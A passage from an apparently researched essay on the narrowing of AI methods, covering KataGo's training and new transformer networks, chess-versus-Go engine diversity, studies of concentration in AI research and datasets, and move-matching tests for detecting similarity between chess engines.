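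Wu also added global pooling. A convolutional layer handles only a small neighbourhood, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Distant parts of a Go board often affect each other; a fight in one corner, for example, can depend on the threats available in another. A pooling layer computes the average and maximum of a quantity over the whole board and feeds them back to every point.

A third change dealt with a shortage of game results, since each game produces hundreds of moves to learn from but only one winner. KataGo searched quickly on three quarters of its turns, which let it finish more games, and thoroughly on the rest. It trained only on the turns it had searched thoroughly.

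Wu measured the effect of each idea by repeating the first two days of training without it. The table gives his estimate of how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each idea.

| Left out | Training time |
|---|---|
| Varying search lengths | 1.37× |
| Extra exploration, removed again from the training targets | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | 1.60× |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | 1.30× |
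| Prediction of ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55× |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, which Wu thought was too low because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He counts the techniques in the last two rows as specific to Go. Their factors multiply to about 2.6, and those of the four general methods to about 3.6.

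These differences in training may matter less for what the networks learn. Discussing Leela Zero in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu said its network almost certainly computes something close to territory, although its developers never trained it to predict ownership.

### Hand-written knowledge in KataGo

The last row of the table covers knowledge that Wu supplied himself. KataGo's network receives 18 yes-or-no facts about each point. Nine mark the stones, the recent moves, the edge of the board and illegal moves. Ordinary code works out the other nine: which stones have one, two or three liberties, which areas are safe even if their owner keeps passing, and which stones a player can capture in a ladder.

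A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps reducing a group to its last liberty until the group runs out of room, often on the far side of the board. A person can follow a ladder easily, but it is long, and a single stone in its path can reverse the outcome. In the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu explained that KataGo's code marks the stones involved in a ladder, but the network still has to learn how much weight to give them. GNU Go's programmers wrote similar routines for liberties and ladders, but they also had to decide how much weight to give the results.

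Wu later added some outside positions to the training. According to KataGo's project history, the run that ended in June 2020 consisted of 117 days without outside data and 40 days of experiments with it. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that human and other positions made up 5 to 10 percent of the data in those experiments. The program either started self-play games from these positions or had its search examine a suggested move in them. One aim was to improve its play in the "flying dagger", an extremely complicated corner opening. KataGo still generated all the training games itself.

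The resulting networks were no stronger against other KataGo networks, and some may have been slightly weaker. Wu hoped they would play better in unfamiliar positions and against other opponents, but he had not tested this. According to KataGo's overview, the current public run also uses outside data.

In late 2020, Wu also brought back an older kind of search rule, one based on local patterns. According to KataGo's notes on its methods, RAVE and many pattern rules had fallen out of use after AlphaZero because a network judges positions so much better. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the five-by-five area around the latest one. If deeper search shows that the network scored some positions in a group too high, KataGo lowers its scores for the others. Stockfish's correction history, described in the previous section, serves a similar purpose. Programmers in both games now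 use search to correct a network's repeated errors.

### New networks in 2026

KataGo has trained in public since November 2020, on games that volunteers generate. Its training page now lists 1,520 contributors and more than 106 million training games. In the most recent week listed, 62 people took part, and one of them supplied 38 percent of the games.

This run now uses networks that outsiders trained. In March 2026 the project announced on its page a strong network by a researcher who goes by hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo. He had trained it mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A larger ZhiziGo network followed on April 8, and the project started using it to play training games. Before the project adopted transformers, KataGo's page listed that network as the strongest with a reliable rating. ZhiziGo thus gave the project a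 stronger network, though not one fully independent of KataGo, and that network's games went on to train later KataGo networks.

The second change was a new network design, the transformer, which is also behind most language models. In a transformer, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point within one layer. KataGo's release notes from May mention experimental code for training transformers, but the engine could not run them until version 1.17.0 on July 29. On August 25 the project uploaded the first transformers to the public run and said self-play would switch to them shortly. A transformer is now the top-rated network. The ratings compare networks at an equal number of positions searched, which favours slow networks, but the project also describes its transformers as more efficient than all its earlier models. It thinks training problems are still holding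 them back.

Other people's tools changed just as quickly. A week after the release, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the company had moved all customers of its game-analysis service to KataGo's strongest transformer.

Chess had made the same switch earlier. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes most of the project's success to a measure of distance based on how chess pieces move, so that two squares a rook's move apart can count as close. Both projects now use the same general type of network as language models, although the chess team had to adapt it to the board.

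### Chess and Go compared

The table compares the two games as they stood in 2026. The chess entries are based mainly on Hartmann's list of engines and TCEC's top division.

| | Chess | Go | Narrowed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search families | Mostly alpha-beta; Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search | Go, mostly before deep learning |
| Evaluation | Small networks with inputs that each team chooses; a large transformer in Leela | Large networks that predict moves and results, all convolutional until recently | Go |
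| Source of training data | Leela's data in several rival engines; own data in others | Mostly own self-play in the open programs; undisclosed for Fine Art and Golaxy | Chess, on the public record |
| Independently trained strong systems | At least eight with their own data | At most six of those described here | Go |
| Effect of hardware cost | One developer can train a competitive engine | Newcomers often start from KataGo's networks or data | Go |

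The row on data is the least certain. Several top chess engines, including Stockfish, trained on Leela's data, but the only clear case of such sharing among the rival Go programs is Leela Zero's use of ELF's games. If the developers at Tencent or Golaxy have trained on KataGo's public games, then Go programs share more data than the row shows, and the next row's count of six independent systems would fall to five, or to four if both have. Six is already a generous count because it includes Leela Zero.

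Most reuse among Go programs involves KataGo. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists special versions for very large boards, for 9x9 boards and for a famous problem from the 1700s, and several of them began as official KataGo networks. Some competitive players privately trained one of these networks further in 2024, and it became available to the public only in April 2025. The small Go network vibego was trained to imitate a KataGo network on positions from KataGo's archive. Someone who compared these programs by name would count members of one family as separate systems.

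Hardware explains part of this. Strong Go networks, unlike NNUE engines, need graphics cards, and generating their training games takes a lot of computing because a large network has to judge every position searched. Still, training a Go program from scratch is now feasible. According to an estimate in KataGo's overview, one top-end consumer graphics card could train a superhuman program within a few months. Catching up with a project that has had six years of donated computing is harder. In an interview with NetEase, Wu said he had published his methods partly so that smaller developers could build their own programs. He also published the networks, and for many purposes it is easier to start from one of those.

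## Counts of methods and datasets across AI research

The idea that AI as a whole is becoming more uniform comes in large part from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford University. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a broad range of data, that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The report describes three stages of homogenisation. Machine learning let developers use the same learning algorithm on many problems instead of writing a separate program for each. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, let them use the same network design as well. With foundation models they can share the trained network itself, and every product built on it may inherit its flaws.

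Some Go programmers have been through all three stages, since they now start from one of KataGo's networks. Bommasani and colleagues gave examples from AI in general, such as the many language-processing systems adapted from Google's BERT, but did not measure the trend. Other researchers have counted papers, datasets and downloaded models.

### Papers

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five approaches. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, the year after a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which a few organisations pursue one line of research and judge it by accuracy alone.

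A method's share of papers can fall even if no researchers stop using it. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration, can track this shift. It is the sum of the squares of each method's share of papers. If five methods have 100 papers each, every share is 0.2 and the index is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If one method grows to 1,000 papers while the other four stay at 100, the index rises to 0.53. It would reach 1 if every paper used the same method.

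Koch and Peterson didn't calculate this index, but their counts show a similar pattern. Their data stop in 2018 and leave out any approach outside their five categories. More recently, the number of papers on some older topics has fallen. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2019–21 and 2022–24. The five topics that declined most, including classical inference and graph learning, were all in machine learning.

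Counts of topics give a different result for the years when deep learning took over. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, picked out the papers on AI from 1.84 million posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to group the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics and measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics, and they calculated it partly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling index takes both into account.

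Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure changed more smoothly and in most versions levelled off earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another topic model, and with the same number of papers from each year, they again found a rise and then stagnation, with a decline in some versions.

AI research therefore covered a growing range of topics in the same years that Koch and Peterson describe as the start of a monoculture. Both results can be right, because the topics include applications as well as methods. Researchers can cover more topics with fewer methods, for example by using one kind of network for translation, medical scans and self-driving cars. This mix of applications and methods also makes the study a poor guide to method diversity alone.

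Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a steadier decline. They measured how much the vocabularies of two randomly chosen papers differ, using about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average distance fell in almost a straight line, slightly more slowly after 2021, while in physics and mathematics it hardly changed. They attribute the fall to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

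This corpus covers all of computer science, so part of the fall in average distance could come from AI's growing share of the field. If AI went from 20 to 50 percent of the papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4 to 25 percent. The average distance would then probably fall even if AI research stayed equally varied. Papers have also become more alike in layout, with the share that follow a standard seven-section order rising from 1 to 19 percent. Standard wording accounted for most of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers, but Bekkerman and colleagues corrected for it only in the health and life sciences.

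Conference papers show the recent turn to language models more directly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The share of papers with a language-model keyword rose from under 4 percent in 2022 to about 19 percent in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from almost none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and graph neural networks both kept growing steadily.

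Khanbayov and Kurban report no overall index of diversity, and their results depend heavily on labels. They count about 300 times as many papers on "large language models" from 2022 onwards as in the five years before. *How Does Research Evolve?*, which covers slightly different years, reports only 2.4-fold growth in the same topic, presumably because its label includes earlier language models.

### Datasets

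AI researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with an agreed task and scoring method. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined how many datasets each research community uses. They drew on Papers With Code, a catalogue compiled by volunteers and automatic searches, and analysed 26,691 papers, mostly from 2015 to 2020, on 133 tasks such as image classification.

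They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. For each task, the Gini is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose researchers use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. Three of the six possible pairs differ by 60 and three by 0, so the average difference is 30. The average use is 25, so the Gini is 30 / 50 = 0.60. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

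| Uses of each dataset | Gini | Herfindahl–Hirschman |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Koch and colleagues estimate that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, the same as in the second row. The rise is hard to interpret because adding datasets that hardly anyone uses also raises the Gini. In the third row, four such datasets raise it from 0 to 0.53, even though researchers have more choice and the other index falls slightly. Something like this may have happened, because most communities created more datasets than they imported but used their own less than the imported ones.

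The trend was weaker in language tasks, where its direction depended on the details of the model. Language researchers also borrowed less data from other tasks. Data made for another task accounted for at least 72 percent of dataset use in half of the computer vision communities, but under 27 percent in half of the language communities. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of use.

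Such concentration could lead systems to make the same mistakes. For example, the sixteen image networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared had all trained on ImageNet. However, counting how often researchers use a dataset does not show whether systems trained on it share mistakes. The catalogue also covered recent papers better than older ones.

### Why so many researchers chose deep learning

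One explanation is that deep learning works on more kinds of problem than its rivals did. The computer vision conference CVPR had no papers on large language models before 2020, but they are now one of its ten most common topics. Researchers outside AI have also turned to deep learning. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that it has grown faster than overall output in all four broad areas of science since 2015, while older statistical techniques such as linear regression have stagnated or lagged behind.

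Koch and Peterson put more weight on how the field judges success. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed competitions in which the most accurate program on unseen data would win funding. In the first speech recognition competition, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, and the BBN program won decisively the next year. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA with helping to move researchers from symbolic AI, which relied on explicit rules, towards machine learning.

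When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds it, much as Ensmenger describes in chess. Koch and Peterson point out that machine learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

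Benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because they coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years. In the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian methods and neural networks all had periods of success. Benchmarks may also be coordinating research less than they used to. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), the benchmarks that model developers highlight now serve more as marketing than as standard measures, although most test science and mathematics.

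Around 2012 researchers also gained much larger datasets and much faster hardware. AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable values, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier network. Its developers could train it because they used graphics cards, which chip makers had designed for video games. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) argues more generally that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of the day, even if other ideas are just as good. Chess fits this account, since NNUE suited the ordinary processors that most engines already used.

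*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's case, argues that benchmarks and deep learning also strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because those networks were hard to understand, researchers found it harder to judge them by anything other than accuracy.

Large networks need a lot of computing power and data, which favours large companies. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks give those companies an advantage, but says benchmarks have undeniably driven progress. Klinger and colleagues tested whether companies do narrower research. In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with company involvement were less diverse on every measure. They also received about twice as many citations on average, so they may have influenced what others worked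 on.

The evidence that companies do narrower research is weaker when organisations are compared individually. In a regression on 188 organisations, several differences were too small to distinguish from chance. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates were imprecise. There was also slight evidence that individual organisations were broadening their research, but the field could still become narrower if they all expanded into the same areas.

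### Variety within deep learning

"Deep learning" is such a broad label that a count using it would put Stockfish, Leela and the model behind ChatGPT in one category. It would also treat Hartmann's sixteen chess engines as a single method, despite their different training data and Patricia's unusual style. Such counts are likely to understate diversity, especially in a growing field. Klinger and colleagues concede that measures based on shares may miss growth in the total number of ideas people are exploring. They add that some diversity may be of little use, for instance if academics stick to older methods because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones.

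Koch and Peterson's best answer is that the older methods had different strengths. A person can follow the steps of a small decision tree, and mathematicians could prove guarantees about some other methods. New designs for large networks do not automatically have these strengths. But this argument is about what researchers have neglected, and it does not establish whether two different deep learning systems will make the same mistakes.

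### Foundation models since 2021

Later evidence best supports Bommasani and colleagues' claim about shared designs. Language models, Leela and the strongest KataGo networks now all use the transformer design. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 2 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that the most common software library there is transformers.

The evidence on shared models is more mixed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of the downloads. Concentration then fell steeply, and the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half, even when each adapted model was credited to the developer of the original.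 The recent success of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, may be the start of a new concentration.

These figures leave out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a downloaded model may never have been used. It has also become harder to check whether rival models learned from the same material, because models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

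Developers of open models thus have more starting points than when Bommasani and colleagues wrote, which weakens the idea that everyone will build on the same few models. The group's worry about shared flaws may still be justified. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) refers to a "robust body of work" showing that language models lack diversity in many respects. Two companies that train separate models on similar text, with similar methods, could produce similar flaws without sharing any weights, and their models would still appear as independent in a count of models or developers.

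## Move-matching tests between chess engines

Chess programmers have been counting how often engines choose the same moves since at least 2010, mostly to detect copying. When engines with neural networks entered these tests in 2020, they agreed with each other much more than hand-written engines did. The neural network engines were also stronger, and some shared a search or a network, so learning is only one possible explanation for the agreement.

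Rival engines used to disagree about which moves were best. *Comparing move choices of chess search engines* (Levene and Bar-Ilan, 2005) compared the five moves that Fritz 8 and Junior 9 ranked highest in each position, and found that they differed substantially even when the engines had up to 30 minutes per position. A comparison of two engines cannot show a trend, and hobbyists ran the larger tests.

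### How Dailey's test works

Don Dailey, a Komodo programmer, wrote the best-known test and explained it in the forum thread *Similarity Detector Available* (Dailey, 2010). The idea came from tournaments where Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, and another programmer, John Stanback, had suspected an entry because its moves matched their own program's too often.

The third version, Sim03, contains 8,238 positions. It gives each position to an engine, stops the engine after a tenth of a second and records its move. After testing every engine this way, it calculates the percentage of positions on which each pair played the same move. A score of 50 percent has a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

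Dailey took 10,000 positions at random from top-level games and removed the 1,762 in which all 18 engines he had tried played the same move. Removing them lowers every score. If two engines match on 60 percent of the remaining 8,238 positions, putting the others back would raise their score to 67 percent. A percentage therefore means little without the set of positions it came from. According to the documentation on rebel13.nl for Simex, a later version of the test, each set needs its own limits for what counts as suspicious. The documentation's example is a well-known collection of test positions that are so easy that the engines' scores look alarming.

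The highest possible score is also below 100 percent, because an engine doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, Hair ran several versions of the engine Toga twice, and each matched itself on about 98 percent of positions. But Kai Laskos, a regular tester on the forum, found that Houdini 1.5 matched a copy of itself on only 68 percent. He expected a higher figure on a single processor core, since an engine that divides its search among several cores is less predictable.

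Dailey thought the test mostly measured the evaluation. In *Similarity Detector Available*, he describes switching off the part of Komodo's search that examines unpromising moves less deeply, a major change that hardly affected Komodo's scores on the test. Giving a program ten times as much time didn't make it look like a different program either. The closest matches to Stockfish 1.9 were the four versions before it, although the engine had improved a good deal in between. If Dailey was right, the test is well suited to comparing hand-written evaluations with learned ones.

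Dailey did not want people to use the test as a "clone tester". Hyatt objected that if people compared enough programs, some unrelated pair would exceed any similarity limit they chose. Dailey replied that unrelated programs sometimes do play alike, and that the test measured how alike programs played.

### Similarity among hand-written engines

In 2011 Adam Hair used the test to look for engines that were more alike than they should be. He began with 37 engines that did not seem closely related. He gave Houdini, the strongest, 10 milliseconds per position and doubled the time for every 100 Elo rating points an engine was below Houdini. On average, the 666 pairs of engines chose the same move in 45.7 percent of positions, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points.

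Some other engines were far outside that range. Loop 2007 matched Fruit 2.1 on 71 percent of positions, and Onno matched it on 68 percent. Onno's author, Onno Garms, replied that he had studied Fruit's public source code and used many similar algorithms, but had written his engine from scratch and copied none of the code. On his account, an author can produce very similar play just by learning from someone else's program. Garms also argued that because Hair had picked the 37 engines for being unlike one another, the spread among them couldn't show how likely a high score was to arise by chance.

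Hair repeated the study a year later in *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited* and found that most of the very similar pairs included an open-source engine. Analysts could still draw different conclusions about a pair from the same figures. In the thread *Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines*, Hair recalled that Miguel Ballicora had found nothing unreasonable in the similarity between Fruit and the first Rybka, while Mark Watkins, who refined Hair's method, had found it abnormally large.

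The largest study of hand-written engines appeared in 2019 on rebel13.nl, the website of Ed Schröder, who wrote the Rebel engines. He and Chris Whittington compared 135 alpha-beta engines, or about nine thousand pairs, on Dailey's positions. They let each engine look only one move ahead, so that its choice of move depended mainly on its evaluation and little on its search.

Engines with no apparent connection matched on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the positions. Schröder and Whittington suggest that a typical position has about three sensible moves, so two engines choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The lower end of the range is less certain. In the forum thread *SIMEX 2.1* (Schröder, 2019), Whittington had cited Booot 6 as an example of an independent engine. It scored 25 to 30 percent against nearly every other engine, but the published study lists its results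 as unreliable.

The study marks scores of 60 percent or more as suspicious. According to Schröder, people argued for 55, 60 or 65 percent when the test was new, and most settled on 60. Whittington tried to interpret the number by comparing versions of Stockfish, assuming that the team released about one a year.

| Years of Stockfish development between versions | Average agreement (%) |
|---|---|
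| 1 | 73.7 |
| 2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 58.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 |
| 7 | 44.0 |
| 9 | 39.1 |

Stockfish versions about two and a half years apart matched on 60 percent of moves. After nine years of development, Stockfish matched its older version about as often as it matched an unrelated engine. Schröder accepts that a low score therefore cannot prove that an engine is original. Komodo changed more slowly, and versions six years apart still matched on 57 percent of moves.

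### Stronger engines that became more alike

Several engines in the 2019 study became both stronger and more similar to a rival from one version to the next. Shredder gained more than 300 Elo points between versions 12 and 13, and its highest agreement with Stockfish rose from 45 to 65 percent. Houdini gained about 180 points between versions 4 and 5, and its agreement with Stockfish 7 rose from 40 to 62 percent. Komodo gained more than 100 points between versions 8 and 9, and its agreement with Houdini 5 rose from 49 to 63 percent. All of these engines used hand-written evaluation functions, so rivals could become much more alike without neural networks.

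In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder repeated the comparison on 160,000 new positions, divided equally among four stages of the game, and found the jumps again. For instance, Komodo's agreement with Stockfish rose by about 15 points around versions 9 and 10 in every stage.

Strength alone does not explain these jumps well. Shredder 13 agreed most often with Stockfish 6 or 7 and less often with later versions. If it matched Stockfish only because both had become good at finding the best move, it should have matched the newest and strongest version most often. Crafty became more similar to Fruit as it became stronger, but its evaluation showed no such relationship with Stockfish's. The study concluded that it made sense for programmers to borrow from stronger evaluations. The test cannot distinguish copied code from ideas that someone rewrote, as Garms says he did,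 but both would make engines more alike in particular ways that greater strength would not.

### Laskos's matrix from November 2020

Three months after Stockfish adopted a neural network, Laskos published a table showing how often 17 engine set-ups chose the same moves, in *Maybe not the best diversity of strongest chess engines under development*. He used Dailey's program with a different set of positions and usually gave each engine a tenth of a second per position. Every result is a multiple of 0.05 percent, which is consistent with a set of 2,000 positions. The sampling error for each pair would then be about one percentage point.

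The pattern is clearest in the results for Stockfish 12, the first official version with a neural network. The table lists its agreement with every other engine that had the same thinking time.

| Compared with Stockfish 12 | Evaluation | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leela with the network LS15 | Network | 66.25 |
| Leela with the network SV3010 | Network | 66.00 |
| KomodoDragon | Network | 64.70 |
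| Stockfish 12 with Igel's network | Network | 63.55 |
| Stockfish 12 with the Night Nurse network | Network | 62.60 |
| Igel 2.7 | Network | 61.30 |
| Stockfish 11 | Hand-written | 56.35 |
| Ethereal 12.75 | Hand-written | 55.40 |
| Komodo 14 | Hand-written | 53.70 |
| Stockfish 8 | Hand-written | 53.35 |
| Shredder 12 | Hand-written | 51.70 |
| Andscacs 0.95 | Hand-written | 49.55 |
| Fruit 2.1 | Hand-written | 35.20 |

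Stockfish 12 matched every engine with a neural network more often than it matched any engine without one. It shared far more code with Stockfish 11 than with Leela, yet its match rate with Leela was ten points higher. It also matched Leela slightly more often than it matched copies of itself that contained other people's networks. Stockfish's network was not trained on Leela's data until later, so that training can't explain the result.

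Leela's use of Monte Carlo tree search does not seem to have made much difference to how often its moves match Stockfish's. In the 2019 Simex thread, Dietrich Kappe reported that Leela's networks often matched each other on 55 to 60 percent of positions or more, but matched Stockfish on only 40-something percent. He wondered whether this was because the networks shared the same search. A year later, Stockfish's moves closely matched Leela's, although Stockfish still used alpha-beta search.

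Averages over the whole matrix show the same pattern. Seven set-ups used hand-written evaluations and seven used networks at the standard thinking time, so each group has 21 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Average agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hand-written engines | 21 | 50.2 |
| The same without Fruit 2.1 | 15 | 54.5 |
| Andscacs, Ethereal, Komodo 14, Stockfish 11 | 6 | 54.4 |
| Seven set-ups with networks | 21 | 62.9 |
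| KomodoDragon, Igel, Leela with LS15, Stockfish 12 | 6 | 63.5 |
| These four hand-written engines against these four with networks | 16 | 53.6 |

The gap of nearly 13 points between the full groups is partly due to Fruit, a much older and weaker program that matched the other six hand-written engines on only 39 percent of positions. Without Fruit, the gap falls to about eight points.

The network group had a different problem, since several of its members were related. Three of the seven used Stockfish 12's search, two used Leela's, and Igel's network appeared in two set-ups. Keeping only one engine from each project raises the network average only slightly, to 63.5 percent. The fairest comparison that Laskos's figures allow is therefore between the two groups of four, which differ by nine points.

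But four engines are a very small sample. The three hand-written engines other than Andscacs average 56.6 percent. Even without networks, Komodo 14 and Stockfish 11, from the two strongest traditional projects, matched on 61.65 percent of positions, slightly more than Igel and Stockfish 12, which both used networks.

Andrew Grant, the author of Ethereal, found the similarity unfortunate but not surprising. He thought the Komodo and Stockfish networks had been trained with the same code, and took some comfort that the two engines still differed more from each other than versions of one engine did. Laskos wanted to add Seer and Halogen, two engines with more original networks, but could not get them to run in the test.

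### How much of the gap comes from strength

In Hair's thread, Dann Corbit suggested that strength might explain agreement, since Morphy, Capablanca and Kasparov would all find some difficult moves that slightly weaker players would miss. Ballicora replied that strength could not explain the very high scores.

The testers disagreed about how much an engine's strength affected its similarity scores. Dailey thought rating had very little influence. Hair plotted 3,403 pairs of engines and found that agreement fell as the difference in rating grew. In a later thread, *Similarity tests*, he said that scores also generally rose with strength, but Sedat Canbaz, who ran a rating list, saw no such relationship in his own results. In Schröder's Simex tests, similarity increased with thinking time. At two and a half seconds per move, Ethereal 11.25, a hand-written engine, just crossed the 60 percent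 threshold with three other engines.

Laskos's matrix also includes results for three of the engines with networks at a full second, which allow a rough check on the effect of strength. The average agreement among KomodoDragon, Stockfish 12 and Leela with LS15 was 65.0 percent at a tenth of a second and 68.8 percent at one second. Under Hair's rule, doubling the time adds 100 Elo points, though Laskos thought 70 to 80 was more accurate. The tenfold increase in time would therefore add about 230 to 330 Elo points, and it raised agreement by 3.8 percentage points. Strength could thus explain part of the nine-point gap but probably not all of it, unless strength gained from a better evaluation raises agreement more than strength gained from extra time.

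The comparisons between the two groups also suggest that accuracy alone does not explain the match rates. Suppose hand-written engines find the best move in 74 percent of positions and engines with networks in 80 percent. Suppose also that their successes are independent and that they match only when both are right. Two hand-written engines would then match on 55 percent of positions, two with networks on 64 percent, and one of each on 59 percent. The first two figures are close to Laskos's averages, but his mixed pairs matched on only 53.6 percent. Engines with networks seem to have shared something that hand-written engines lacked.

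This calculation cannot measure how much of the similarity was due to learning. Hand-written engines may have shared some mistakes too, which would raise their average and hide part of the effect of strength. Still, when Laskos gave the three neural-network engines ten times as much time, their average agreement with the four hand-written engines fell slightly, from 53.6 to 52.8 percent. That agreement should have risen if all engines were simply converging on the best moves.

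A clustering test from March 2021 separates the two groups less clearly. In the thread *Simex including NNUE* (jjoshua2, 2021), a participant called gaard gave engines up to a second on each of 3,600 positions and arranged the engines in a tree by how often they chose the same move. Stockfish 13, KomodoDragon, Fat Fritz 2, Nemorino, RubiChess and Igel, which all had networks, formed one family. That family also included Ethereal 12.75, which had a hand-written evaluation and which Laskos had placed with the older type. Two other recent engines with hand-written evaluations, Komodo 14.1 and Booot 6.4, were on the next branch. One would expect this arrangement if an engine's strength or date mattered as well as its type of evaluation.

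The closest pair in gaard's test was Stockfish 13 and Fat Fritz 2, which chose the same move in about 63 percent of positions. The two engines differ mainly in their networks, so replacing the network changed many of the moves. Laskos found almost the same match rate when he put other networks into Stockfish 12.

A set of positions with many unusual openings might also have produced different averages. Frank Quisinsky, another tester, told Laskos that every engine he had examined that used a neural network had trouble in complicated lines of the Dutch Defence and the King's Indian. Laskos thought that hand-written engines struggled there too but that NNUE engines were probably worse, and he considered adding King's Indian positions to his set.

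### Swapping networks and comparing scores

Putting one engine's network into another engine can show whether the network or the search makes two programs agree. Schröder tried this in autumn 2020 and reported the results in the thread *NNUE variation* (Schröder, 2020). At one second per move, Minic chose the same move as any other engine on at most 48.3 percent of positions, while all the other pairs agreed on at least 54.8 percent. Tony P., a participant in the thread, said he could have guessed from the results table alone which engine's network was trained on different data.

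Schröder found that Minic was using one of the networks Sergio Vieri had trained for Stockfish. When he gave Minic a network trained on its own data, its similarity to the other engines hardly changed. When he gave it the official Stockfish 12 network, its similarity rose with thinking time, as it did for other engines. But RubiChess also behaved like the others when he gave it Minic's network. The network alone therefore did not explain Minic's low scores, and the experiment did not show what caused them.

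By March 2021 Schröder had switched from comparing engines' moves to comparing the scores they gave to positions. *NNUE Research Project* (rebel13.nl, 2021) begins by stating that similarity tests based on moves are generally known not to work for NNUE. The page doesn't explain why, but in his earlier tests Schröder had found a lot of variation between networks, even among the last seven by Vieri. The new method squares the difference between two engines' scores for each position, averages the squares over all positions and takes the square root. If two engines differed by 30 hundredths of a pawn in half the positions and by 90 in the other half, the result would be about 67. Schröder left out scores of ten pawns or more.

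The clearest comparison is Schröder's test of two networks by Minic's author against the Stockfish 12 network. The one trained on Stockfish data differed from it by 75 points, and the one trained on Minic's own data by 96. The Stockfish 12 and 13 networks differed by 60 points. Fat Fritz 2 differed from Stockfish 13 by only 51, so it was closer to Stockfish 13 than Stockfish 12 was.

In the discussion that followed (*NNUE Research Project*, Schröder, 2021), the programmer Connor McMonigle pointed out that the method might mostly be measuring differences in scale. An engine that doubled all its scores would still prefer the same positions, but the measured difference could be large. Whittington therefore published correlations, which are unaffected by scale. Fat Fritz 2 still correlated slightly better with Stockfish 13 than Stockfish 12 did, at about 0.95 against 0.94. Of Minic's two networks,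 the one trained on Stockfish data still correlated better with Stockfish 12, but the gap was much smaller, at 0.91 against 0.88. Shared data seems to have made the scores more similar, though by less than Schröder's first figures suggested.

Neither method shows whether networks score positions more alike than hand-written evaluations do. Schröder warned against using his program on hand-written engines because he expected too many false alarms. Hair had compared the scores of 47 older engines years earlier, but his searches looked six turns ahead, three per side, and he used different statistics, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

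### Later tests

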